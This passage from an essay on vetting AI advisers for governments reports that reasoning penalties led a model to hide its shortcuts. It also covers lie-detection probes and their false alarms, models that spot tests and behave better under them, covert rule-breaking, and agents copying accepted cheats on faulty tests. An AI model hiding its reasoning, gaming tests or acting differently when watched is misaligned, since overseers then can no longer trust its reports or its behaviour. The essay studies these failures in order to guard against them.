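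If those signs accurately reflect the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were about 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen fewer mentions of shortcuts and might have thought the training was working.

In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests the penalty caused the change. Google had applied the penalty by accident, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why the company doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A government choosing an AI adviser should ask whether the developer has penalised what the model writes in its reasoning, even by accident.

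A model may also be able to control what it writes. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than all current models on a test of this ability. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test didn't exist yet.

### Reading a model's internal states

A model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its answer from them. Researchers can look for patterns in these numbers that accompany lying. To build a simple detector, known as a linear probe, they record activations while a model gives answers they know to be honest or dishonest. They then find weights w₁ to wₙ that best separate the two groups:

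score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations for a new answer. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the probe raises an alarm.

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI, tested probes like this on an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. With the threshold set so that it flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught between 95% and 99% of the deceptive answers in their tests. They considered this promising but not good enough as a robust defence.

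An alarm from a lie-detection probe shows that a model's internal activity resembles its activity during known lies, but not why the model might be lying or what it believes. The alarm can also be false, because a probe may learn to detect the topic of deception instead of lying itself, and so flag an honest answer about fraud. Researchers usually get their example lies by instructing or pressing a model to deceive, and a lie told to further the model's own plan might produce different internal activity. A probe also can't detect honest errors, because the model isn't lying when it makes them.

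### What an alarm is worth

A detector with impressive scores can still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose 1% of an adviser's answers are dishonest. A detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. For 10,000 answers, the results would be:

| | Dishonest answers | Honest answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| No alarm | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |

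Only 95 of the 590 flagged answers, about 16%, are dishonest. As with the headache patients, most alarms are false because the problem is rare. A minister who dismissed the adviser after one alarm would probably be doing so over an honest answer.

The alarm is still useful. When it goes off, the estimated chance of dishonesty rises from 1% to 16%, which justifies a closer look. When it doesn't, the chance falls to about 1 in 1,900.

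Catching more lies would barely make the alarms more reliable. Even if the detector caught every dishonest answer, only 17% of its alarms would be correct. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would make 49% of alarms correct. Adding a second detector with the original error rates would help even more if the two detectors' mistakes were independent, because 78% of the answers that both flagged would be dishonest. Two probes trained on the same examples would probably share many of their false alarms, so the gain would be smaller.

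The calculation also assumes that 1% of the answers are lies, but nobody knows the real rate. An adviser with aims of its own wouldn't spread its lies evenly over 10,000 answers. It might answer every routine question honestly and lie about whether to allow the new model. If the government thinks there is a 20% chance of a lie on that question, an alarm raises the chance to about 83%, and no alarm lowers it to about 1%. The lower figure is reassuring only if the detector catches this kind of lie as reliably as the ones in its tests.

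### Models that recognise a test

All these methods can fail if an AI behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues asked AI models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test record as more test-like about 83% of the time. People did better, at 92%, but newer models may well have caught up.

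A model can behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained the model o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But they also found that the trained model recognised tests more often, and that recognising a test made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

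Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it. This is less reassuring if the model could tell it was being tested.

Developers can also estimate how much of a model's good behaviour depends on believing it is being tested, by finding and suppressing the internal activity associated with recognising a test. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. Developers may not find every signal, though.

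A government could also reduce the risk by choosing a less capable adviser. Redwood Research recommends that the first AI systems people defer to be no more capable than top human experts, partly because weaker systems are less likely to scheme. This is another reason to have an existing model advise on a stronger one.

Ministries also have a large supply of real work, which laboratory testers often lack. Officials can take old files, change the names and some of the facts, and mix them with current ones. If the adviser can't tell which files will affect a decision, it can't save its lies for those. This works well for routine questions about ceasefires or budgets, but less well for the decision about the new model, because a government will seldom face such a question and the adviser may already have read in the news that the decision is real.

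## Finding bias and errors that AI systems share

An adviser can report its beliefs accurately and still mislead a government if those beliefs are biased. Human advisers pick up bias from other people, and AI systems pick it up from text that people wrote, which is why many people distrust AI judgement. A government needs to know whether anyone can find the bias and correct for it. This is sometimes easier with an AI, because testers can ask it the same question a thousand times with one word changed.

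### Where bias gets in

Some bias comes from the training text. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) found that models from four competing makers share a pattern of errors about the world's writing systems, and attributes it to the text they all learned from. Adding more text may not help. Susienka points out in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that the more widespread an injustice is, the more likely a model is to absorb it. A better approach is to compare the model's answers with what actually happened, though the records of what happened may also be biased. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely, they will make more arrests there, and a model that learns from arrests will overestimate crime there.

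Human ratings can also bias a model. If most raters share a political outlook, a model can earn high ratings by expressing it. Developers can recruit raters with different outlooks and check whether these groups reward different answers.

Developers also write rules for their models, sometimes to correct an earlier bias. In 2024, Google gave its Gemini image generator hidden instructions to show a diverse range of people, because earlier systems had produced stereotypes. Susienka recounts that a request for German soldiers in 1943 then produced a racially diverse group. Forethought wants developers to publish such rules. Outsiders could then check them for bias, though they would still have to test what the rules do in practice.

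Finally, an AI's developer may profit from certain answers. Forethought suggests comparing the AI's behaviour on questions that differ only in what they imply about its developer's interests. For example, testers could give an AI the same safety report twice, once with its developer's name on it and once with a rival's. Developers may also face political pressure. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic was advertising its neutrality while the Trump administration campaigned against "woke AI".

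### Mirrored questions

Testers can measure political slant by asking a model for the same help on behalf of opposite sides. Anthropic calls its version "Paired Prompts". In an example from eWeek, testers ask the model in one prompt to argue that the Affordable Care Act, an American health insurance law, strengthens healthcare, and in another to argue the opposite. A grader then compares the two replies. If one is a full essay and the other is three sentences and a warning, the model has favoured a side.

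In November 2025, Anthropic published even-handedness scores of 95% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 94% for Claude Opus 4.1, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4, according to *Anthropic details how it measures Claude's wokeness*. Newer models have since replaced these. The grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it graded its own replies as well as those of the other models. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts with GPT-5 as the grader. The two graders differed most over Llama 4, so its low score depends partly on which model grades it. One reason for the difference is that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of replies in which one sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

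In a different test in October 2025, OpenAI asked its models about 100 topics, wording each question five ways with different political slants, according to *OpenAI is trying to clamp down on ‘bias’ in ChatGPT*. The models stayed close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted questions but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones, according to a summary in the Civic Tech Field Guide. OpenAI measured 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models.

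Mirrored questions can reveal a slant that the previous section's test with two officials would miss. That test compares what an adviser tells different audiences, so an adviser that gives everyone the same slanted answer passes it.

Testers can also ask people with opposed views to rate the same answers. If an AI summarises the arguments about a new dam, supporters and opponents should each think it has stated their case fairly. *Intellectual freedom by design* describes feedback sessions that OpenAI has held with groups across the political spectrum. To measure bias this way, testers would need each group to rate identical answers without seeing the other group's ratings. Even then, both groups might approve of an answer that repeats a mistake they share.

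Forethought also proposes testing whether people answer questions about a topic better or worse after discussing related matters with the AI. If they do worse, the AI may be misleading them even if everything it told them was true.

### When the facts favour one side

Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no agreed definition of political bias. In Anthropic's test, "no slant" means that both sides get equally good help. That standard is sensible when users want help arguing a case, but poor when they ask what is true. If nine out of ten good studies find that a proposed dam would flood a town, an answer that gives both sides equal space is misleading. A high score for even-handedness therefore doesn't show that a model's factual answers are unbiased.

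For questions that events settle, testers can look at the direction of the errors:

signed error = forecast probability − outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't)

Suppose an AI forecasts events that the government wants to happen. It gives them an average probability of 60%, but only 50% of them happen. The average signed error is +0.10, so the forecasts lean towards what the government wants to hear. If 60% of the events happen, the forecasts have no lean, even if the opposition dislikes them. This method doesn't work for disagreements about values, because no outcome can settle them.

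Some shared biases are not political. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three models, all now outdated, on 568 settled yes-or-no questions. On average, they overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points. An AI adviser with this bias will overstate the chance that a ceasefire collapses if asked whether it will collapse, and the chance that it holds if asked whether it will hold. The minister's staff can check for this by asking both questions in separate conversations. If the answers are 40% and 75%, at least one is too high, because they add up to 115%.

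### Different models, same mistakes

A minister worried about one AI's biases might consult several AIs. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so they would have matched a third of the time by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

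*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion after comparing 130 models with a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers, and question difficulty explained little of this. AI judges also gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, which is a reason to be careful with tests in which one AI grades another.

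Asking the same model repeatedly is even worse. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined the replies of an older model, GPT-4.1, to hard science questions, each asked 50 times. When at least 80% of the replies to a question gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 48% of the time.

### What a panel is worth

Correlation measures how closely two advisers' errors go together. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match. Suppose each adviser's error has variance v, a measure of how widely the errors spread. Averaging m independent advisers cuts the variance to v/m. If every pair of advisers has correlation r, averaging n of them cuts it only to v × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Setting these equal gives the number of independent advisers that the panel is worth:

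m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five models with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to about one and a half independent advisers. Adding more models barely helps, because the equivalent number of independent advisers can never exceed one divided by the correlation, which here is about 1.7.

| Correlation | 3 advisers | 5 advisers | 10 advisers | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
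| 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven makers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, but this would have been about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

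The formula can also make a large panel look safer than it is, because it accounts only for correlations between pairs of advisers. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 makers on 330 maths problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (about 5%), roughly 2.5 times as many as the pairwise correlations predicted. Voting could not have produced the right answer to those 17 problems, because none of the models had it.

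Spiro reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the three models' forecasting errors, which, in the formula, would make them equivalent to only 1.2 independent forecasters. That correlation overstates how similarly the models reason, because their errors on each question are all measured against the same outcome. Two forecasters who always give probabilities close to 50% will have almost perfectly correlated errors, even if the small differences between their forecasts are random.

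### When combining forecasts helps

A panel can still be useful, especially for probabilities. The squared error of a panel's average forecast of an event always equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. Suppose two models give an event chances of 60% and 80%, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. The combined forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09. That is lower than the average error but higher than the better model's, and nobody could have known for certain beforehand which model would be better.

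Combining models with weights learned from settled questions can work better than taking a simple average. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) used 160 earlier questions to learn how much weight to give each of 15 models. On 94 later questions, the weighted combination had a better Brier score than any single model.

The most useful member of a panel may not be the most accurate one. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) looked for the best team of five forecasts from a pool of five models. Grok 4 was only the third-best forecaster alone, but leaving it out worsened the team's forecasts most, because its forecasts differed more from the others'. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were almost interchangeable. The study used only 113 questions, so the exact ranking may not hold elsewhere.

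### Making advisers more independent

Choosing models from different makers does little on its own to reduce the errors they share. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studied pairs drawn from 15 open models. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families cut the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose slightly.

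Their formula helps to explain this. If two models each accept a share p of false claims, both will accept the same false claim at a rate of

p² + r × p(1 − p)

If two AI advisers each get 20% of questions wrong and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will be wrong on 9.8% of questions. Cutting the correlation to 0.26 reduces that to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 and halving each adviser's error rate reduces it to 4.2%. A government therefore shouldn't choose a much weaker second adviser just because it is different from the first.

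Choosing models from different countries doesn't guarantee independence either. One of the most closely correlated pairs in Kohli's panel was Mistral's model, from France, and DeepSeek's, from China. Differences in training data and methods may matter more. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that distinct training text may explain Grok 4's independence, and a model they had trained specifically for forecasting was also relatively independent of the others.

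A government can also give each AI adviser different evidence, which helps to prevent herding, according to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026). It can include human advisers as well. Kohli estimated that human panels were about twice as independent as the AI panel, but used the majority vote of those same people as the right answers.

Stronger models will agree more often even if they share no flaws. Two advisers who are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of questions. But Kim and Goel, with their colleagues, found that models' mistakes are growing more similar too, so agreement on an unsettled question could come from accuracy or from shared flaws. For example, models trained on papers written before OpenAI's matrix multiplication proof would probably have wrongly agreed that the exponent was 2, as many researchers expected.

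A ministry can decide how much to trust its panel's unanimous answers by checking how often such answers were right on similar, settled questions. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check for unsettled questions, which is to ask each model about a claim and its opposite. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, they share an error that can be detected without knowing the right answer. In the models' written answers, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of shared errors. It misses shared errors when the models consistently accept a false claim and reject its opposite.

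Forethought suggests that political groups that distrust one another could each train their own truth-seeking AI and see whether the answers converge. Convergence would be stronger evidence if the groups also used different training text.

### Cheating that spreads

Advisers can lose their independence by reading each other's work. Vaid studied this with programming problems that each included one faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. A cheating agent broke the instructions by writing code just to pass the faulty test.

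Only 7% of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94% of those who had seen a teammate's accepted cheat. Apparent permission was part of the reason. Adding one sentence stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat, compared with 4 of 68 without it. Telling agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance of the teammate's cheat cut copying only from 96% to 68%.

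Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came before the cheat was marked as accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one marked as accepted. In another experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. The number fell to 12 with one warning and to 2 with two.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' work, and planted one cheater in each network. Cheating rose from 11% of agents to 30% within three rounds, but warnings limited it to 12%. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. In a separate experiment, however, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't.

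Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. All the tasks were programming problems, so the rates may differ for agents that write policy advice.

Discussion between advisers can still help. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* describes research in which groups of different models became more accurate after deliberating, while groups of copies of the same model didn't. A ministry can get both independent answers and the benefits of discussion by collecting each adviser's answer and reasons before any of them sees the others', then letting them discuss. The staff will then still have all five original answers if four advisers change theirs to match the fifth.

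## Moral questions and other questions of value

A government deciding whether to allow the training of a much stronger model needs an estimate of the danger. It also has to decide how much danger it may impose on the public, which even a perfect estimate can't settle. Smaller decisions also combine a question of fact with a question of value. A doctor may know that one treatment gives a patient an extra year and another gives fewer months but less pain, without knowing which the patient should want. Few people mind taking an expert's word for the facts in such cases, but many philosophers think it is odd, or even wrong, to take anyone's word for what is right.

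### Why people hesitate to defer on morals

*Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) describes someone wondering whether it is acceptable to eat meat. They can ask a friend whether animals suffer and simply believe the answer. But if the friend says only that eating meat is wrong, and they adopt this view without knowing why, Hills thinks they may have gained moral knowledge but not moral understanding, which consists of abilities. People who understand why something is wrong can follow an explanation of it and give one in their own words. They can also work out the verdict from the reasons and the reasons from the verdict, including when the case changes slightly. People develop these abilities through practice, so they can't acquire them just by being told the verdict.

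Someone without this understanding also can't act for the right reasons. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because a friend said it was right does the right thing, but Hills denies that the action has moral worth. She still allows exceptions, such as a case described by the philosopher Karen Jones. Peter opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it, so when women tell him that a man is sexist, he should believe them even if he can't see why.

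Sarah McGrath raises a different problem. Nobody has an independent check on moral experts. If a forecaster predicts rain, anyone can look out of the window. To find out whether a moral adviser is usually right, people can only compare the adviser's verdicts with their own moral judgements, which are what they hoped to improve. In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), McGrath presents the reluctance to defer as a puzzle for moral realists, who believe in objective moral facts. If such facts exist, why shouldn't people learn them from experts, as they learn chemistry?

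### The case for deferring anyway

Paulina Sliwa thinks there is nothing wrong with moral deference itself. As Hills reports her argument, the examples that make it look bad have other faults. Some disturb us because a person doesn't know something basic, such as that killing innocent people is wrong. Others concern questions so controversial that nobody could expect to find a reliable adviser. In the rest, the person seems to be dodging responsibility. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) adds that relying on moral testimony may be less than ideal without being bad.

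David Enoch's 2014 defence of moral deference is about risk to other people. He imagines a man who supported several of his country's wars at the outset and later judged each of them unjustified, while a friend opposed them from the start. Another war is now likely, and the man again feels sure that it is just. Enoch thinks the man should defer to his friend, because if he trusts his own judgement for the sake of his moral understanding, the people who may die in an unjust war bear the risk.

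The example also partly answers McGrath. The man can check his friend's judgement against what he himself concludes years later, when he is calmer and better informed. A ministry could test an AI similarly by recording its moral advice on past decisions and comparing it with what officials think after a long review. The officials would have to complete the review without reading the AI's advice, and they might still all share the same mistake.

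### Which doubts are stronger for AI

The lack of an independent check is a bigger problem with AI than with people. We judge a friend's moral sense partly by how she lives, such as whether she is kind to people who can't repay her. A chatbot has no comparable life to observe, and it can write well about kindness regardless of how it would act if it had real power.

*Limitations of Computational Morality* argues that people shouldn't easily defer to AI on moral judgements because it can't bear responsibility for them. An AI's moral mistakes would also spread further than a person's, because a popular model advises many millions of people and might persuade those who would otherwise have noticed its error.

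Hills's worry about understanding should be weaker for a chatbot, at least in principle, because a chatbot can explain its verdict, answer objections and invent new cases for the user to practise on. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can give people moral understanding when it is cooperative rather than mainly a matter of deference. Character also matters less for a ministry than for a person, since a ministry has no character to improve. But a ministry owes the public reasons for its decisions, and it can't meet that obligation just by saying that an AI advised them.

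*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains the suspicion of moral deference differently. Deferring on morals seems odd because it resembles deferring to a peer, someone no better placed to judge than you are. An AI that had considered far more arguments than any person, and had no stake in the outcome, might not be a peer. But users would need evidence that this made it better at moral questions, so McGrath's problem still applies.

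### Advisers that apply your values and advisers that correct them

In 2018, Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an "artificial moral advisor" based on the ideal observer, an imaginary judge who knows all the relevant facts, has no personal stake and is always consistent. The user supplies the values, so users with different values would get different advice. Someone who wants to avoid cruelty to animals but has little money could ask what to buy, and the advisor would have far more information about farms and prices than they do. In 2024, Giubilini and colleagues suggested a version that uses a language model personalised with information about the user's values and past choices.

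People can check much of what this kind of adviser does. The user can say whether it has described their values correctly, and most of the rest is fact and logic. But it serves bad values as efficiently as good ones, so a minister who cares nothing about foreigners would get excellent advice on how to exploit them.

If an AI adviser may object and correct its user, somebody has to decide what it should correct people towards. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes an early program called MedEthEx, which learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. For each possible response, the ethicist rated how strongly four duties applied: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. The program then looked for a rule that explained all the verdicts. Because it needed one definite answer for each case, it couldn't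 learn from two ethicists who disagreed, and could at best predict what its own trainer would have said.

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, list other proposals, from programs that reduce a user's biases to machines that take over moral decisions completely. Some philosophers prefer a Socratic adviser, which questions people instead of giving verdicts. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes this adviser's aim as encouraging users to challenge their assumptions and reason for themselves. If a minister would accept a 1% risk of disaster from a domestic AI company, a Socratic adviser might ask whether the minister would accept the same risk from one in a neighbouring country.

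An adviser can also steer people through the questions it asks. If it challenges cautious ministers but not bold ones, it will produce bold decisions without ever recommending one. Testers could check for this by playing both kinds of minister and comparing how hard the adviser questions each.

### How people rate AI's moral advice

Several experiments have found that people think highly of AI's moral advice. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing who had written them, and preferred GPT-4's to those written by people. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* attributes the higher ratings to the wording. The human answers in Aharoni's experiment came from undergraduates, so GPT-4 also had fairly weak competition.

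*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with a much stronger opponent, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* advice column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance.

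Wharton researchers Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, used 20 dilemmas from the same column and gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, which reduced differences in style. In a pilot with 187 people, those who compared GPT-4's answers with Appiah's without knowing the sources chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. Experts (academics and clergy) chose GPT-4's 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made these comparisons, so the result is compatible with no preference.

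The main experiment had 642 participants in three groups.

| What participants saw | Share of choices favouring AI |
|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 27.4% |
| Both answers, with their sources | 46.8% |
| Both answers, without their sources | 53.7% |

The gap between the last two rows is good evidence that people rate advice lower when they know it comes from an AI. The jump from the first row is harder to interpret because the first group said whom they would rather ask, while the others said which answer was more useful. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that this change of question may explain part of the difference.

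They also conclude that AI can deliver ethical advice of expert quality, but their experiment measured only what people thought of the advice. High ratings do not show that the advice is right, because raters judge moral advice by the moral views they already hold, and advice that repeats their mistakes will seem wise to them. If a newspaper in a slave-owning society had run the same experiment, its readers might have rated an elegant defence of slavery highly.

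### Do people follow the reasons or the recommendation?

Persuasiveness is no better as a sign that advice is right. Landes and colleagues gave people small everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, as promised, or to a stranger for $300. GPT-4o wrote advice for both sides. In a study of 189 people, those who read the selfish advice answered about 13 points more selfishly, on a 100-point scale, than those who read the unselfish advice. Whether the researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to a philosopher made no significant difference, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

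In the next study, 490 people first answered a dilemma, then chatted with an AI that gave either sensible or absurd advice on other problems. The absurd version told one person to deal with lazy teammates through interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant. When the AI then gave selfish advice on the original dilemma, people moved about 18 points towards the selfish choice, with no significant difference between the two versions, even though they rated the absurd one far lower.

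A final study of 663 people varied the reasons given for the selfish choice. Some people read good reasons, some read a bare recommendation followed by a neutral summary of the dilemma, and some read nonsense about fortune-telling squirrels. The good reasons were no more persuasive than the bare recommendation. The nonsense moved people about 7 points away from the selfish choice.

Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to each piece of advice if it "seems good enough". The participants had nothing at stake, so a minister considering a war might read more carefully. But these results suggest that attaching reasons to an AI's verdicts may not be enough to give people moral understanding. A ministry could have its AI set out the arguments on each side without a recommendation, so that officials must weigh the arguments themselves.

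### Wei Dai's worry about philosophical progress

If ratings can't show that an AI is good at ethics, people might instead check whether its reasoning is making progress. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, doubts that anyone knows how to tell. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai contrasts philosophy with mathematics, where a proof can end a debate. Philosophers keep producing new arguments and counterarguments, and no fixed number of rounds is sure to settle a question.

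Dai compares this to a computer that can revise its answer any number of times. It eventually settles on the right answer but doesn't signal that it has finished, so someone who checks after a hundred years still can't tell whether the answer is final.

Developers could train an AI to imitate human philosophers, who think of new ideas, judge existing ones, and gradually change how they do both. Dai sees two obstacles. First, although the AI might learn to judge ideas from examples, good new ideas are too rare to provide much training data, and the gradual changes happen inside people's heads, where nobody can record them. Second, people can't know whether the imitation is close enough unless they understand how philosophy works. The AI might argue like a good philosopher for years and then settle on conclusions that humans would never have reached.

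If an AI concluded that people alive in 500 years matter far less than people alive today, a government could find every step of the argument plausible and still not know whether the conclusion was right. In Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, Dai discusses whether the wisdom of the leading AI systems will inevitably lag dangerously behind their skill in coding, maths and science.

### Replies to Dai

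The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful, and in *Can AI do philosophy?* estimates a chance of about 60% that the world could in principle build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions. One reason is that humans already seem to have some philosophical knowledge, even though evolution selected them for reproduction, not philosophy. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* considers the philosopher Timothy Williamson's view that philosophy, like mathematics, is a science but not a natural science. If so, AI that becomes good at other sciences may need fewer special skills for philosophy than Dai fears.

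#### Testing methods on questions with answers

Bentham's Bulldog describes a plan by Carl Shulman to build several very capable AI systems that reason in different ways. One might give more weight to simple theories, another to intuitions about particular cases. Researchers would see which systems did best in mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask those systems the philosophical questions.

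Forecasting scores could expose careless or biased reasoning, but they can't test moral starting points. Two systems might forecast equally well even if one treats an animal's pain as seriously as a person's and the other ignores animal pain. Their scores wouldn't show which was right. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the plan could fail for this reason.

#### Looking for agreement

If systems that reason very differently reach the same moral conclusion, they might agree because it is true, or because they learned it from the same books. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* tested models on dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one group of people or another. Most models in OpenAI's GPT-4o family agreed with each other, and favoured law-abiding people about twice as strongly as human respondents did. That agreement is probably better evidence about how OpenAI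 trained the models than about ethics.

Agreement between AI systems would be stronger evidence if they reached a conclusion that most of their training text rejected. But when a commenter suggested comparing models with each other and with human reasoning, Dai replied that the models might all fail on a class of problems that nobody had yet thought to test.

#### Following the argument

People can often recognise good philosophy that they couldn't have produced. Many philosophers once accepted that knowledge is justified true belief. In 1963, Edmund Gettier refuted this in three pages, with counterexamples that a student can check in minutes. A simpler example is someone who glances at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time. They have a justified true belief about the time, but they don't know what time it is. If an AI found arguments like this in ethics, people could see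 for themselves that it was making progress.

However, it is usually easier to check that a theory fails than that it is correct, and some arguments may be too long or difficult for anyone to follow. For these, Bentham's Bulldog suggests that human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, not on whether the philosophers agree with the conclusions. The best systems would then grade the next generation, and so on.

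Mistakes could build up over generations. If each generation has a 5% chance of introducing a serious error that all later ones inherit, the chance of getting through ten generations without one is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Another difficulty, raised by Bentham's Bulldog, is that the ideal follower of Kant may reason exactly as well as the ideal utilitarian, in which case grading for skill would never decide between them.

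### If there are moral facts, and if there aren't

How much more an AI could know about morality than people do depends partly on what morality is. If there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks, an AI could be right where all of humanity is wrong, and deferring to it could prevent terrible mistakes. But the AI's judgement would also be hardest to check in this case, because even a conclusion that everyone accepted after long reflection could be false.

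Suppose instead that what is right depends on what people would value if they were well informed and had thought hard. An AI could still know this better than they do, and Bentham's Bulldog points out that claims about what people would value are easier to verify. For instance, an AI could predict what a citizens' assembly will think about a risky technology after a month of study. Researchers would hide the prediction from the members to avoid influencing them, then compare it with the assembly's conclusion. One problem is that a second assembly might reach a different conclusion after hearing the same evidence in a different order. On this view, it also matters that AI reasons in ways people would endorse, which is a reason to want the kind of AI Carlsmith describes in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*.

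If moral judgements only express personal attitudes, nobody can be an expert on which basic values to hold. Hills notes that this would easily explain why deferring on morals seems pointless, although the puzzle remains for more sophisticated versions of the view, which allow talk of moral truth. An AI could still point out conflicts in people's values, correct their factual mistakes and look for compromises. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), Bentham's Bulldog imagines a parliament of moral theories, in which each theory gets votes according to how many people would accept it after reflection.

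Ministers can't wait for philosophers to settle which of these views is true, and an AI's opinion on that is as hard to check as its other opinions on ethics. But they can ask for advice that is useful whichever view is true. They can ask whether the new model should be allowed under several sets of values, and which value changes the answer. The AI might reply that allowing it is acceptable to someone who would risk one life to save ten, but not to someone who thinks the public must consent to the risk first. Officials can check most of that reasoning, and voters can see which values the minister chose.

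## What people do with AI advice, and when to overrule it

A ministry can consult a competent, honest and unbiased AI and still decide badly, because its officials may reject good advice or accept bad advice. Researchers call these errors under-reliance and over-reliance, and experiments have found many examples of both.

### Do people decide better with AI?

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the pairs did better than people alone but worse than whichever partner was better alone. They tended to do worse than the better partner on decision-making tasks. If the AI was the stronger partner, adding a person usually made the results worse. The experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023, so most of them tested much weaker systems than today's.

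In the same year, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors a set of difficult cases and let half the doctors use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, which is not a significant difference. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

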